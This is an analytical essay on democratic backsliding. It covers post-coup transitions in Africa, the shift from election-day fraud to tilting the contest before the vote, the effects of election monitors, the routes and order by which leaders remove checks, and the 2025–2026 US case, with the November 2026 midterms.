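| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Elected, of doubtful standing | December 2026 | Election put off until November 2028 | No vote yet |

None of the five countries where soldiers removed an elected government has held a presidential election since, although Madagascar's deadline has not yet passed. Guinea and Gabon, the only two countries that have voted since their coups, were already autocracies. The coup leader won in both, and only Gabon met its deadline.

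Elections in Guinea, Gabon and Chad show how the transition can favour its organisers. According to the *2026 State of Civil Society Report* by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, a constitutional referendum in Guinea removed restrictions that barred junta members from running. The coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, then won an election in which major opposition figures were in prison, in exile or off the ballot. In Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema claimed more than 90% of the vote. In Chad, Mahamat Idriss Déby, ruler since 2021, won an election in 2024, and parliament abolished presidential term limits the following year. These results do not belong in Bermeo's count of coup-makers' victories, which covers only elections that Western observers found acceptable.

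Mali has waited more than six years for elections, about as long as the slowest countries in Bermeo's sample. It adopted a new constitution in 2023, but on the sixth anniversary of the coup there was still no timetable for returning to elected institutions, according to Journal du Mali's *Six ans après, ce que la transition a changé* (2026). The junta has dissolved all political parties. General Assimi Goïta was still transitional president on 3 December 2026 (Amoussou, *Lutte antiterroriste au Mali*, 2026). In Burkina Faso, Captain Ibrahim Traoré's government dissolved the electoral commission and, in February 2026, all political parties.

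The Sahel juntas also promised to defeat jihadist insurgents. That promise has no natural deadline, and a continuing war gives a junta a reason to keep postponing elections. Global Rift's *The Sahel's Juntas Promised Security. They Delivered a Siege* (2026) describes how fighters killed Mali's defence minister in April 2026 and announced a blockade of the capital. In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tchiani did not set his three-year limit until weeks after the coup, when neighbouring states were threatening to intervene. Niger's coup may therefore not count as promissory under Bermeo's test, which requires a promise in the takeover statement itself.

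If coup-makers promise elections mainly to limit foreign penalties, weaker foreign pressure should make those promises easier to break. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have left the Economic Community of West African States, the regional body that had pressed them to hold elections, and Goïta met President Vladimir Putin in Moscow in October 2026. CIVICUS describes the African Union as unable or unwilling to enforce its rules against coups. But foreign pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Gabon voted four months early. Its leader was likely to win, so he had less reason to delay.

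Guinea-Bissau's junta broke its promise to hold elections on the first anniversary of its coup. According to ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026), a decree moved the presidential and legislative elections from December 2026 to 26 November 2028. The decree's stated reason was a lack of the technical, material and financial conditions for a credible vote.

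Madagascar might seem more likely to return to democracy, since mass protests preceded its coup and Dahl and Gleditsch consider popular mobilisation important. Its military ruler, Colonel Michaël Randrianirina, gave the Southern African Development Community a plan for a 24-month transition starting in January 2026. *Transition de la Refondation* (Mandimbisoa R., 2026) reports that in August he announced a first vote for July 2027, probably on a new constitution, with the presidential election to follow before the end of that year.

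That schedule is already under strain. allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026) reports that the national consultation on reforming the country's institutions is behind schedule and will not finish until between March and May 2027. In November the constitutional court favoured holding the referendum before the presidential election. The Rio Times' *Madagascar May Hold Only One Vote in 2027* (2026) says a presidential vote in 2027 now looks harder to hold. The draft budget for that year still includes money for both.

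## From stuffing ballots on election day to tilting the contest beforehand

Elected governments, like Guinea's junta, can tilt an election before anyone votes, though they usually take more care to appear fair. According to Bermeo, this manipulation has partly replaced open cheating on polling day, but electoral misconduct as a whole has not declined.

### What election-day fraud requires

Stealing an election on the day takes many party workers to stuff the boxes, polling officials to look away or write down false counts, and clerks further up to enter the false totals. Rundlett and Svolik (2016), in *Deliver the Vote!*, point out that local operatives carry out most fraud, which makes it hard for the incumbent to control. Operatives can expect a reward if they cheat for the winner but risk prosecution if they cheat for the loser, so they look for signs of who will win and tend to move as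 a herd. They deliver more fraud than necessary when the incumbent looks safe, and hold back when the incumbent looks weak and the extra votes would matter.

Election observers make cheating riskier. In Armenia's 2003 presidential election, international observers visited polling stations almost at random, so those stations should otherwise have resembled the rest. Good Authority reports that the political scientist Susan Hyde compared the two groups and concluded that the observers reduced fraud.

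Independent observers can visit only a fraction of polling stations, and they can't see officials add up the results elsewhere. To check the official total, they can run a parallel vote count, in which they record the count at a random sample of stations and use it to estimate the national result. If the sample puts the president on 46%, with a margin of error of two points, and officials announce 54%, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. In the Philippines in 1986, an independent count helped to show that Ferdinand Marcos had lost.

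Callen and Long, in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, tested a related method in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. They warned some polling centres that researchers would photograph the local tally sheets and compare them with the official totals. The warning cut theft of election materials by about 60% and votes for politically connected candidates by about 25%. Such checks catch officials who change the numbers after the count, but they don't detect false ballots already in the box or affect who was allowed to stand.

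Exposing fraud can also reduce a ruler's support at home. In survey experiments in Russia, Reuter and Szakonyi (2021) told some voters about fraud by candidates of the ruling party, United Russia. Support fell much more among the regime's strong backers than among voters with weak ties to it. Open fraud may therefore alienate the people a ruler most depends on.

### Fewer fraud allegations, more harassment

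Bermeo showed the change with two sets of figures from elections that Western organisations monitored. The share of elections in which monitors alleged vote fraud fell between the early 1990s and 2011–12. The share with harassment of the opposition rose between the early 1990s and 2006–10, as did the share in which opposition leaders were disqualified.

These numbers are small. Fraud allegations never exceeded 14% of monitored elections in a period, and neither harassment nor disqualification exceeded 10%. If monitors attended 100 elections in a five-year period, a change of five percentage points would mean five elections. The last period in the fraud series also covers only two years.

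Monitors don't choose elections at random, but a change in which elections they observed cannot easily explain both trends. If they had gradually moved towards countries with cleaner elections, fraud allegations would have fallen even if no government had changed its behaviour, but harassment should have fallen too. A harder problem is that the figures record allegations, which also fall when governments get better at hiding fraud.

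Other evidence supports a decline in open fraud. Bermeo cites experienced observers who noticed the decline and a 2015 study of African elections in which experts rated the vote count higher than any other part of the process. She describes near-consensus that open fraud has declined but continuing debate about why.

### Tilting the contest, from registration to the courts

The political scientists Nic Cheeseman and Brian Klaas argue that rigging increasingly happens three to four years before polling day, according to a summary of their work by IFES, an organisation that supports election authorities.

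Registration rules determine who can compete. Ivory Coast introduced a rule that presidential candidates and their parents must be Ivorian, which kept former prime minister Alassane Ouattara out of the 1995 and 2000 elections. In Ukraine, President Viktor Yanukovych's government banned multiparty electoral blocs, which made it harder for small opposition parties to combine their votes. Leaders who evade term limits also use eligibility rules to keep themselves on the ballot.

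District lines can turn a minority of votes into a majority of seats. In a country with five districts of 100 voters each, 275 people might support the opposition and 225 the government. If the government draws the lines so that two districts contain 95 opposition voters each and the other 85 are spread evenly across the remaining three, it easily wins those three districts, taking 60% of the seats with 45% of the vote.

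Changes to the threshold for victory can have a similar effect. A pact between Nicaragua's two largest parties lowered the share of the vote needed to win the presidency in one round from 45% to as little as 35%. Daniel Ortega, who was in opposition when he made the pact, won with 38% in 2006, in an election that international monitors endorsed.

The election commission often decides which parties qualify, who staffs the polling stations and what result to announce. A government that packs the commission gains an advantage before the vote and the means to falsify the count afterward. Nord and colleagues find that election authorities lost autonomy in 28 countries between 2015 and 2025, including Cambodia, Ivory Coast and Serbia.

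During the campaign, a government can limit what voters hear about its opponents by controlling the state broadcaster or frightening private ones. Under Rafael Correa, Ecuador made journalists liable for information that was not "true, verified, opportune [and] contextualized", a standard that almost any critical report could fail. Nord and colleagues find that government efforts to censor the media worsened in 44 countries over the same ten years, more countries than for any other indicator they track.

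Misuse of state money is harder to police, because governments everywhere like to spend before elections. In Georgia's 2008 presidential contest, Mikheil Saakashvili mixed new welfare programmes with campaigning, and observers hesitantly endorsed the result. Proving abuse usually means showing that officials spent public money to benefit their party, which is difficult when a new pension or clinic also benefits the people who use it.

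Prosecution can remove a rival at any stage, including after polls have shown which candidate threatens the government. The government can also defend the charges as legitimate, since some opposition politicians do break the law. Foreign observers who arrive a few weeks before the vote are poorly placed to judge whether a tax or corruption charge is genuine.

### Did election monitors cause the change?

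Hyde and Emily Beaulieu argue that monitoring pushed governments towards these methods. Foreign donors reward elections that monitors approve, and a government that refuses monitors looks as if it has something to hide. Leaders who intend to cheat therefore invite monitors and choose methods that they are less likely to notice or condemn.

Their evidence comes from opposition boycotts. Beaulieu and Hyde studied 453 elections in 107 countries between 1990 and 2002. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *In search of fair elections*, they found that boycotts were 19% more likely when monitors were present, and that monitors attended 63% of the boycotted elections. If monitors simply made elections fairer, opposition parties should be more willing to take part when monitors attend. Hyde argues that an opposition party most fears a biased election that monitors then certify as fair. In separate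 work with Angela O'Mahony, she extended the argument to government spending before elections.

Armenia seems to fit this shift from election-day fraud to earlier manipulation. The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?* reports that monitors condemned the 2003 election for fraudulent voting and counting. Before the 2007 parliamentary election, President Robert Kocharian's government fostered biased media coverage and pressed public employees to campaign for the government. Pro-government parties won, and the monitors judged the election acceptable.

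The same article summarises a study by the political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno of 944 elections between 1990 and 2007. They found that high-quality monitoring was associated with later declines in the rule of law, public administration and media freedom. If governments respond to monitors by manipulating courts and broadcasters, the damage may last well beyond the election. But monitors tend to go where they expect trouble, so some of these declines might have happened anyway.

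Judith Kelley (2011), in *Do International Election Monitors Increase or Decrease Opposition Boycotts?*, makes that objection about boycotts and then tests the substitution argument. She reasons that if governments can easily switch to subtle methods, monitored elections should have little blatant cheating and subtle irregularities in its place. She uses US State Department reports to grade irregularities in elections between 1975 and 2004 from none to major.

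Neither prediction held. Of 419 monitored elections with detailed data, nearly 27% had major cheating before or on election day. Elections with major administrative problems, which a government can blame on inexperience, also had major blatant irregularities two-thirds of the time. When a country reduced blatant cheating from one election to the next, its administrative problems usually stayed the same or shrank, and the presence of monitors made little difference. Kelley also compared similar elections with and without monitors and found that boycotts were less likely when reputable organisations monitored the vote.

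Kelley, however, counts media restrictions and abuse of government resources as blatant cheating, while Bermeo treats both as strategic manipulation. The 27% figure therefore doesn't show that ballot stuffing remained common. Kelley separately checked for a shift from election-day to pre-election cheating and found no sign that monitors caused one, but she acknowledges that her data would miss a shift to undetected methods.

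The disagreement is mainly about cause. Bermeo notes that Kelley rejects the trade-off but agrees that most electoral misconduct now occurs before polling day. Monitoring probably changed some governments' methods, as in Armenia, but Kelley's results cast doubt on whether monitoring explains the general trend.

Governments can also change who observes an election instead of how they manipulate it. After Zimbabwe's violent 2002 election, the Organisation of African Unity called the vote free and fair, while the Commonwealth condemned it. Morrison, Savun and colleagues studied conflicting verdicts between 1990 and 2012 in 115 countries that were not liberal democracies. They found less protest and other contention after elections that observers disagreed about, and argue that the disagreement leaves people unsure how bad the election was. A ruler who invites a friendly delegation may therefore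 benefit even if stricter observers report everything they see.

### Elections since 2015

V-Dem's Clean Elections Index measures how free and fair national elections are, from registration to the count. Nord and colleagues report how many countries' scores changed substantially over two ten-year periods.

| Period | Countries improving | Countries declining |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2000 | 43 | 17 |
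| 2015 to 2025 | 7 | 22 |

Elections have clearly stopped improving overall, but the index cannot show whether ballot stuffing has returned, because it combines polling-day fraud with earlier manipulation. Most countries did not change enough to appear in either column. Fewer countries declined in election quality than in freedom of expression, which worsened in 44. That is what one would expect if governments put more effort into controlling what voters hear than into falsifying their votes.

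International IDEA, an organisation that supports democracy worldwide, found a similar pattern in *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026). More countries declined than advanced for the eleventh year in a row. Freedom of expression, press freedom and the effectiveness of parliament were among the areas with the most extensive declines. Yet 81% of its indicators across all countries showed no change, which is closer to stagnation than to a sudden collapse.

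Open fraud has not disappeared. After Mozambique's October 2024 election, European Union observers reported unjustified changes to results at polling stations and in district offices. The Constitutional Council lowered ruling-party candidate Daniel Chapo's share of the vote from about 71% to 65% but confirmed his victory. In Tanzania a year later, officials credited President Samia Suluhu Hassan with about 98% of the vote. Tundu Lissu, the leader of the main opposition party, was in jail on a treason charge, and the authorities had barred his party from the election. African Union observers still reported ballot stuffing.

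Nord and colleagues classify both countries as electoral autocracies, so these elections do not directly contradict a claim about democracies, but they support Kelley's view that governments often combine crude and subtle methods. Bermeo's fraud series stops in 2012, so it cannot show whether the decline has continued since then.

### When rulers return to open fraud

Tilting the contest improves a government's chances but doesn't guarantee victory. A ruler may discover only on election night that the advantage was too small, and by then it is too late to disqualify a candidate or redraw a district. The ruler can then only accept defeat, falsify the result or stop the process by force.

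During Ukraine's 2004 presidential campaign, the government cracked down on independent media, and someone poisoned the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko. When these advantages were not enough, officials falsified the vote in favor of the prime minister, Viktor Yanukovych. The Wilson Quarterly notes that the United States and the European Union condemned the election only after evidence of falsification emerged. The Supreme Court annulled the result after mass protests, and Yushchenko won the repeat vote.

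Fraud is least dependable when local operatives expect the ruler to lose, because they then have little reason to take risks, as Rundlett and Svolik's argument implies. Changing the totals centrally requires fewer people, but records from individual polling stations can expose the lie, as the opposition's tally sheets did in Venezuela in 2024. A ruler can also use force. *When Do Governments Resort to Election Violence?*, which covers elections between 1981 and 2004, identifies fear of losing and weak limits on the incumbent's power as central to a government's decision to use violence.

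Hassan faced no serious opponent in Tanzania, so fear of defeat does not explain the fraud there as easily. Local officials may have inflated the vote to please a president who was certain to win, which would fit the oversupply of fraud that Rundlett and Svolik describe. The government may also have wanted a high official turnout to hide how many people stayed home.

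## How an elected leader removes checks, in what order and how fast

An elected leader who wants to tilt the next election usually has to weaken other institutions first, because disqualifying a rival or packing an election commission requires a new law, a friendly court or a compliant official. The method depends largely on the leader's support in the legislature and among voters.

### Three routes to aggrandizement

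In *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, Riedl, McCoy and colleagues compared 15 countries where democracy had eroded and found three routes by which leaders escape the checks on their power. In legislative capture, a leader with a disciplined legislative majority passes laws that weaken the courts, the media and civil society. In plebiscitary override, a popular leader without a legislative majority asks voters to approve changes that the legislature would block. In an executive power grab, the leader acts without approval from the legislature or voters.

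| Route | What the leader needs | Where opponents can block it | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative capture | A disciplined party or coalition that controls the legislature | National and local elections, especially when protest feeds into the campaign | Hungary, India, Moldova, Poland, Serbia, Turkey |
| Plebiscitary override | Broad popularity, and a high court that lets the vote go ahead | The courts at the outset, then the referendum and the assembly election | Ecuador, Venezuela |
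| Executive power grab | Weak or divided opponents, and armed forces that do not resist | Courts, election authorities, the armed forces, state governments, mass protest | Brazil, Malawi, Tunisia |

In the other four countries, rival politicians shared power at the expense of ordinary citizens, which did not always strengthen the executive.

An executive can grab power through a self-coup, as Kais Saied did in Tunisia, or through slower abuses, such as filling independent agencies with loyalists or using tax officials to harass critics. Riedl and colleagues count self-coups as a form of aggrandizement, while Bermeo treats them separately.

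Legislative capture is the most common route in the sample. A single majority can pass a media law, change how judges are appointed and decline to investigate ministers. Some early steps look routine, such as a change to parliamentary procedure or a harmful clause in a long bill of popular measures. Courts offer limited protection because a large enough majority can fill them with its own supporters.

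But a leader who claims authority from winning elections has to keep holding them. Turkey's opposition did well in the local elections of 2019 and 2024. In Poland and Moldova, protests over reproductive rights and corruption encouraged opposition parties to form broad coalitions, which later removed the government. Opponents give up this opportunity when they boycott elections, as Venezuela's opposition did in 2005. That boycott gave President Hugo Chávez total control of the legislature and, through it, of courts and media where his opponents still had influence.

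Plebiscitary override usually begins when a crisis has discredited the established parties and an outsider wins the presidency. When Chávez won in 1998, he and his allies held only about a third of legislative seats. He called a referendum on electing an assembly to write a new constitution, then held elections under the new rules and won a majority, which allowed him to use legislative capture too. Opponents had their best chance to stop him at the start, because the old constitution had no procedure for such an assembly and Chávez needed the Supreme Court's consent.

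A power grab is the most visibly autocratic route. Saied succeeded because the opposition was divided, the armed forces backed him and nobody could enforce the court rulings he ignored. Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro was in a weaker position because he had no legislative majority, state governors had their own budgets, and the election authorities were part of the judiciary. When he refused to accept defeat in 2022, many politicians in his own party had good reason to accept the results because they had just won office in the same elections.

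In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), Haggard and Kaufman draw on sixteen cases from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States to identify three causes: polarization, the ruler's control of the legislature, and abuses small enough to divide and confuse the opposition. In Venezuela, however, Chávez gained control of the legislature only after he had started to rewrite the rules. A legislative majority can therefore be an early result of aggrandizement as well as a condition for it.

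Both studies selected countries where backsliding had already happened. They are good evidence of how leaders remove checks, but they can't show how often a leader with a disciplined majority tries to do so, and many such leaders never try.

### Ecuador under Rafael Correa

Correa won Ecuador's presidency although his party held no seats in Congress. In 2007 he followed Chávez's example by holding a referendum on a constitutional assembly. The constitution did not provide for such an assembly, so he needed the country's highest court to accept it. Riedl and colleagues note that the opposition parties did not oppose the referendum and then failed to coordinate in the election for the assembly. Correa's movement won a supermajority in that election.

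Few people protested at first when the assembly displaced Congress, because Congress was already discredited. The 2008 constitution concentrated power in the executive, particularly over the appointment of judges. In the elections that followed, Correa's party, which had held no seats about two years earlier, won a strong majority in the new legislature.

Correa could now seek changes through a referendum or through the legislature. In 2011 he held a referendum that bundled several proposals together and gave him further control over the judiciary. His government also restricted the press and changed the electoral rules. In 2015 he used his legislative majority to abolish the limit on presidential re-election. Riedl and colleagues suggest that protests may have made a referendum look too risky.

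His opponents had some success outside the national legislature. They won elections for mayor and governor, although their attempt to recall the president failed. Ecuador's indigenous movement, which had helped bring down three earlier presidents, did best when it campaigned on widely popular causes, such as opposition to damaging oil and mining projects. Protests spread after the price of oil fell in 2014.

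Correa did not run in 2017. Riedl and colleagues think the long series of protests contributed to his decision, and that he considered himself too unpopular to win. His former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, ran in his place and won. Moreno then surprised Correa by opening corruption investigations into him and restoring the limit on re-election through a referendum, the same method Correa had used to get around Congress in 2007.

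The recovery was incomplete. Nord and colleagues date its end to 2022 and now list Ecuador as possibly starting to autocratize again. They link the latest decline to the heavy-handed response to organised crime under President Daniel Noboa, who won office in 2023 and again in 2025.

### Autocratic legalism and the evasion of term limits

Correa's methods are an example of autocratic legalism, the use of lawful procedures to escape the limits that the law is supposed to impose. Besides passing new laws, a government can apply old ones selectively. In India, Narendra Modi's party has regularly used a 1985 law against legislators who defect from their parties. Earlier Turkish governments had used restrictive laws against Islamists, Kurds and the radical left, and Erdoğan's government used them against its critics in general.

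Acting legally helps a leader most while some independent body can still object. Once leaders control the courts, Riedl and colleagues note, they may ignore their own constitutions and order judges or intelligence agencies to pursue opponents.

Leaders who use legal means also avoid the foreign penalties that coups attract. Pousadela (2026), in *The Legal Path to Autocracy*, points out that presidents who rewrite the rules to stay in power have so far faced no such penalties. In July 2026 Zimbabwe's president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, signed an amendment that lengthened his current term from five years to seven and moved the next general election from 2028 to 2030.

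Term limits are an obvious target because they can remove a president who would otherwise keep winning. Grothe and Vaughan (2026), in *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a report for Freedom House, found that in at least 36 countries the current head of state had changed the limits or benefited from a change. Their examples include several methods:

- Rahmon of Tajikistan removed the limit through a referendum in 2016. Officially, 95% of voters approved a broadly worded question.
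- Nayib Bukele of El Salvador used a legislature full of loyalists. In July 2025 it abolished term limits and lengthened the presidential term from five years to six.
- Umaro Sissoco Embaló of Guinea-Bissau relied on a Supreme Court ruling to postpone the election due in November 2024 by a year.
- Vladimir Putin of Russia moved to another office, serving as prime minister from 2008 to 2012. Constitutional changes in 2020 then discounted his earlier terms, so he could stay in power until 2036.
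- Faure Gnassingbé of Togo changed the system of government. A new constitution in 2024 created a powerful post with no direct election and no term limit, and he took it.

More than 85% of the leaders in the count govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free, and the rest (at most five, if the total is 36) govern Partly Free countries. The leaders who evade term limits today are therefore mainly established autocrats. The count doesn't show how many of these countries were democracies when their leaders first changed the rules, so it cannot measure how often evasion leads to democratic breakdown.

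Leaders' attempts to extend their time in office can fail in more democratic countries. In Senegal, President Macky Sall tried to delay the election of February 2024, but the Constitutional Council overruled him and the country voted in March. Leading figures in Indonesia's governing coalition stopped President Joko Widodo from seeking a third term. In 2007, Venezuelan voters rejected Chávez's first proposal for indefinite re-election. It did not cover mayors and governors, so his local allies had little reason to bring out their supporters. He included them in a second proposal two years later and won.

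Evading term limits can also provoke a coup. Soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras in 2009 after he tried to hold a referendum on term limits. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé used a new constitution to win a third term in 2020, and the army overthrew him in 2021.

### Which checks fall first

If leaders tend to remove checks in the same order, the early steps could serve as a warning. In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022) looked for such an order in 69 completed episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. Sixty-two of them ended in democratic breakdown. The study excluded 12 episodes that were still under way.

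The researchers used 31 V-Dem indicators: seven for horizontal accountability (checks by the legislature and the courts), thirteen for diagonal accountability (from the media and civil society), and eleven for vertical accountability (from elections and political parties).

They then compared every pair of indicators. If one was higher than the other more than half of the time, they inferred that the higher one declined later. The comparison ignores how long each stage lasted, so a fast episode and a slow one can follow the same order. Here is an invented episode with three indicators, each scored from 0 to 4:

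| Stage | Legislative oversight | Press freedom | Suffrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Suffrage is higher than oversight in four of the five stages and higher than press freedom in three. Press freedom is higher than oversight in three. An indicator's score is the number of other indicators that are usually higher, minus the number that are usually lower. Oversight therefore scores 2, press freedom 0 and suffrage −2. A higher score implies an earlier decline, so the inferred order is oversight, press freedom, suffrage.

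In the data, horizontal accountability tended to fall first, followed by diagonal and then vertical accountability. Legislative oversight and journalists' safety from harassment were among the early losses, while suffrage and multiparty elections usually lasted longest. The researchers had expected the media and civil society to suffer first, based on the political scientist Juan Linz's 1978 study of democratic breakdown. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the researchers' study, found the same order in 63 episodes of autocratization up to 2022.

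The method is weak in one respect, because it infers timing from levels. If oversight in the invented episode had stayed at 1 throughout, it would still score 2 and appear to have declined first, even though it never declined. The finding that courts and legislatures decline first may therefore partly reflect checks that were already weak when the episode began. The researchers compared starting levels across historical periods, which supports their conclusions about change over time more than the overall order.

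The order also varied between countries. Where democracy had a long history, censorship and repression of civil society came relatively early, perhaps because a leader facing strong courts finds journalists and charities easier to attack. In countries with less democratic experience, the high court and the election authority lost their independence sooner. Since 1994, legislatures, courts and some aspects of elections have declined earlier in the process than before, and the media and civil society later.

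The media is a more prominent target in other evidence. Sebastian Hellmeier and colleagues compared eight of the most marked declines between 2010 and 2020 and found that governments typically repressed the media, universities and civil society before they changed formal institutions such as elections. Nord and colleagues find that censorship worsened in 32 of the 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025, while legislative oversight weakened in only 19. But these figures measure how common each tactic is, not the order in which leaders used them, and many of the 44 countries were already autocracies with few checks left to remove. All of this evidence fits the idea that leaders usually leave the formal right to vote until last.

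### Do the episodes that end in breakdown look different?

Sato and colleagues found that leaders removed checks in much the same order in the 62 episodes that ended in breakdown as in the seven that did not. The ordering scores from one group explained about 79% of the variation in the scores from the other.

Legislative oversight of the executive, the legislature's willingness to investigate it, and the autonomy of the election authority fell noticeably earlier in the breakdown cases. This makes sense because a leader who has weakened all three faces few questions about wrongdoing and has a say in who runs the next election. Where democracy survived, critical media coverage and the overall fairness of elections declined relatively early instead.

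The comparison includes only seven survivors, so one unusual country could change the result. The researchers offer two explanations for the similarity. Outside conditions, such as the economy, may matter more than the order of the steps, or small differences in order may have large effects. Their data cannot show which is right, so an early attack on the election authority is a reasonable cause for concern but not a tested predictor of breakdown.

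### How fast: the United States in comparison

The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues compare this fall with the early years of four leaders known for eroding democracy gradually. The yearly rates below are rough averages calculated from their figures.

| Leader | Time taken for a similar fall | Average loss per year |
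|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | Two years | 0.11 |
| Viktor Orbán, Hungary | More than four years | About 0.05 |
| Aleksandar Vučić, Serbia | Eight years | About 0.03 |
| Narendra Modi, India, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | About ten years | About 0.02 |

The American figure includes a loss of 0.04 in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The other 0.18 came in 2025, the largest one-year fall in the American record since 1789. Over Trump's whole first term, the score fell by 0.12, from 0.85 to 0.73.

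Much of the change came from Congress's weaker check on the president. The US score for legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in more than a century. The score for judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Trump signed 225 executive orders that year, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. The administration cancelled or redirected spending that Congress had approved and dismissed inspectors general at at least 17 agencies.

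This was mostly what Riedl and colleagues call an executive power grab. They say leaders generally choose that route when they don't control the legislature, but Trump's party held majorities in both chambers. Those majorities were large enough to protect him from investigation but far too small to amend the constitution, which may explain why he governed by decree.

V-Dem's experts reassess election-specific indicators only in years when a country holds a national election, so the American election scores for 2025 still describe the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. If a government packed an election commission the year after a vote, its election scores would not reflect the damage until the next national election.

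This limited how far the American score could fall in 2025, because elections weigh heavily in the index. It also complicates the comparison, since a decline over four or more years will normally include at least one fresh assessment of elections. The American fall came almost entirely from other parts of the index, above all checks on the president. That makes its speed more striking, but such losses may be easier to reverse than a rewritten constitution, because a change of majority can restore congressional oversight. The scores also depend on expert judgement, which has the problems discussed earlier.

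A leader who moves fast at the start will not necessarily last longer, and one who starts slowly can still lose power. Orbán and Vučić took years to do comparable damage and held on for a long time, but De Backer (2026) notes in *Trump's midterm defeat will be celebrated* that Orbán was defeated in April 2026 and Vučić fell that October.

### Two readings of the November 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Grossman (2026) reports in *Massive Midterm Rebuke, Still More Democratic Backsliding* that they won Senate seats in Georgia, North Carolina and Ohio, all states Trump had carried two years earlier. Kenworthy (2026) gives an estimated turnout of 49% in *The 2026 US Midterms*, very high for a midterm.

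Some observers concluded that the danger had been overstated. The political scientist Frances Lee had predicted in September that the midterms would follow their normal pattern, a position she called "falsifiable optimism". In an interview after the elections, *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), she said she had been "too cautious", pointing to the high turnout and the failure of gerrymandering to protect the governing party's majority. Her prediction deserves more weight than later explanations because she made it before the vote.

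The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that democracy "never was under threat" during the election cycle. He had argued in 2018 that the federal government was too large and unwieldy for any would-be autocrat to control.

*The new consensus about Trump and democracy is wrong* (Beauchamp 2026) answers Cowen and disputes essays by David A. Bell and in *The Atlantic*. Beauchamp had expected American democracy to survive, but he thinks it survived because Trump met strong opposition and was often incompetent. He argues that much of what Cowen considered impossible then happened. The Justice Department brought baseless cases against Trump's enemies, and the broadcasting regulator used its licensing powers against critics. Nearly 20% of the federal workforce left in the first 18 months of the term.

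Beauchamp writes that Congress did little to resist. It twice let the White House withhold money through a "pocket rescission", in which the president asks Congress to cancel spending so late in the financial year that the money expires before Congress acts. The Supreme Court ruled against Trump on tariffs, birthright citizenship and a plan to disrupt postal voting, but it allowed mass dismissals of federal employees and weakened the Voting Rights Act, which led to new gerrymanders.

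Other writers accept that the threat was real but disagree about how much of it remains. In *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, McFaul (2026) describes Trump's autocratic project as "now winding down". In *A Remarkable Moment in U.S. History*, Zimmer thinks the path to consolidated authoritarian rule is closed but the government remains acutely dangerous. In *The most dangerous way to misread the midterm results*, Gessen (2026) warns that midterm voters express dissatisfaction with the present, while presidential voters act on their hopes and fears about the future. Instability can therefore help an autocratic leader in a presidential election, even if that leader caused it.

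The governing party lost a national election and control of Congress, which is strong evidence that the United States still met the minimum standard for democracy. The result is weaker evidence for Cowen's claim that there had been no threat, because a leader can seriously try to remove checks and fail. His argument about the size of the government looks even weaker, given how quickly Trump gained control of major agencies.

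Before the vote, however, the political scientist Lucan Way said in an interview that "competitive authoritarianism" would persist even after a Democratic wave (Bacon 2026, *America's Authoritarian Era Won't End Next Week*). In such a regime, opposition parties can compete and sometimes win, but on unfair terms. An opposition victory alone does not rule out competitive authoritarianism, though a victory this large makes it harder to argue that the terms were very unfair.

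The pattern Sato and colleagues found helps explain why both sides have good evidence. Legislative oversight and investigation collapsed early in the United States, as they did in many democracies that later broke down. But the government did not gain enough control over elections to protect its majority.

From January 2027 the new majorities can investigate the executive again, which should reverse some of the steepest losses in V-Dem's scores. Undoing what Trump did by decree will be harder, because a new law needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Beauchamp expects Trump to pose a different kind of threat in 2027 than he did while his party controlled Congress.

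## Why small steps meet less resistance, and when a leader strikes

A president who closes parliament overnight gives opponents an obvious moment to act together, while one who weakens it over several years does not. That moment matters because a judge, soldier or protester who defies the government alone risks dismissal or prison and usually achieves nothing, but thousands who defy it together can stop it.

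### Resistance as a coordination problem

Suppose a president gives 100 senior officials an illegal order that will fail if at least 40 of them refuse. Sixty think the order is wrong, but each will refuse only if confident that enough others will too. All 60 refuse and the order fails if they have that confidence, but nobody refuses if they lack it, even though their opinions of the order are the same in both cases.

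*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) describes the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Limits on government last when they are self-enforcing, meaning officials have their own reasons to respect them. As *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) summarises Weingast's model, a constitution works like an agreement between two social groups to rebel together if the ruler violates either group's rights. Such an agreement is hard to reach because the groups' interests differ, and a ruler can attack one group while leaving the other alone.

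People can coordinate more easily around a focal point, an event or rule so conspicuous that everyone expects everyone else to react to it. In Fearon's model, a ruler divides public resources among citizens, who can protest at some personal sacrifice. The ruler falls only if enough of them protest. When citizens see only how the ruler has treated them personally, and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler can keep all the resources. Regular elections solve this problem because everyone knows when the next one is due and can see if the ruler cancels it. Citizens also learn from the results how many others are dissatisfied.

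Fearon calls subtle fraud the potential "Achilles' Heel" of this solution. A government might prosecute one opposition politician, put supporters on the electoral commission and pad the vote in a few districts. People notice different steps and disagree about what they mean, so no single step makes it clear to them that it is time to resist.

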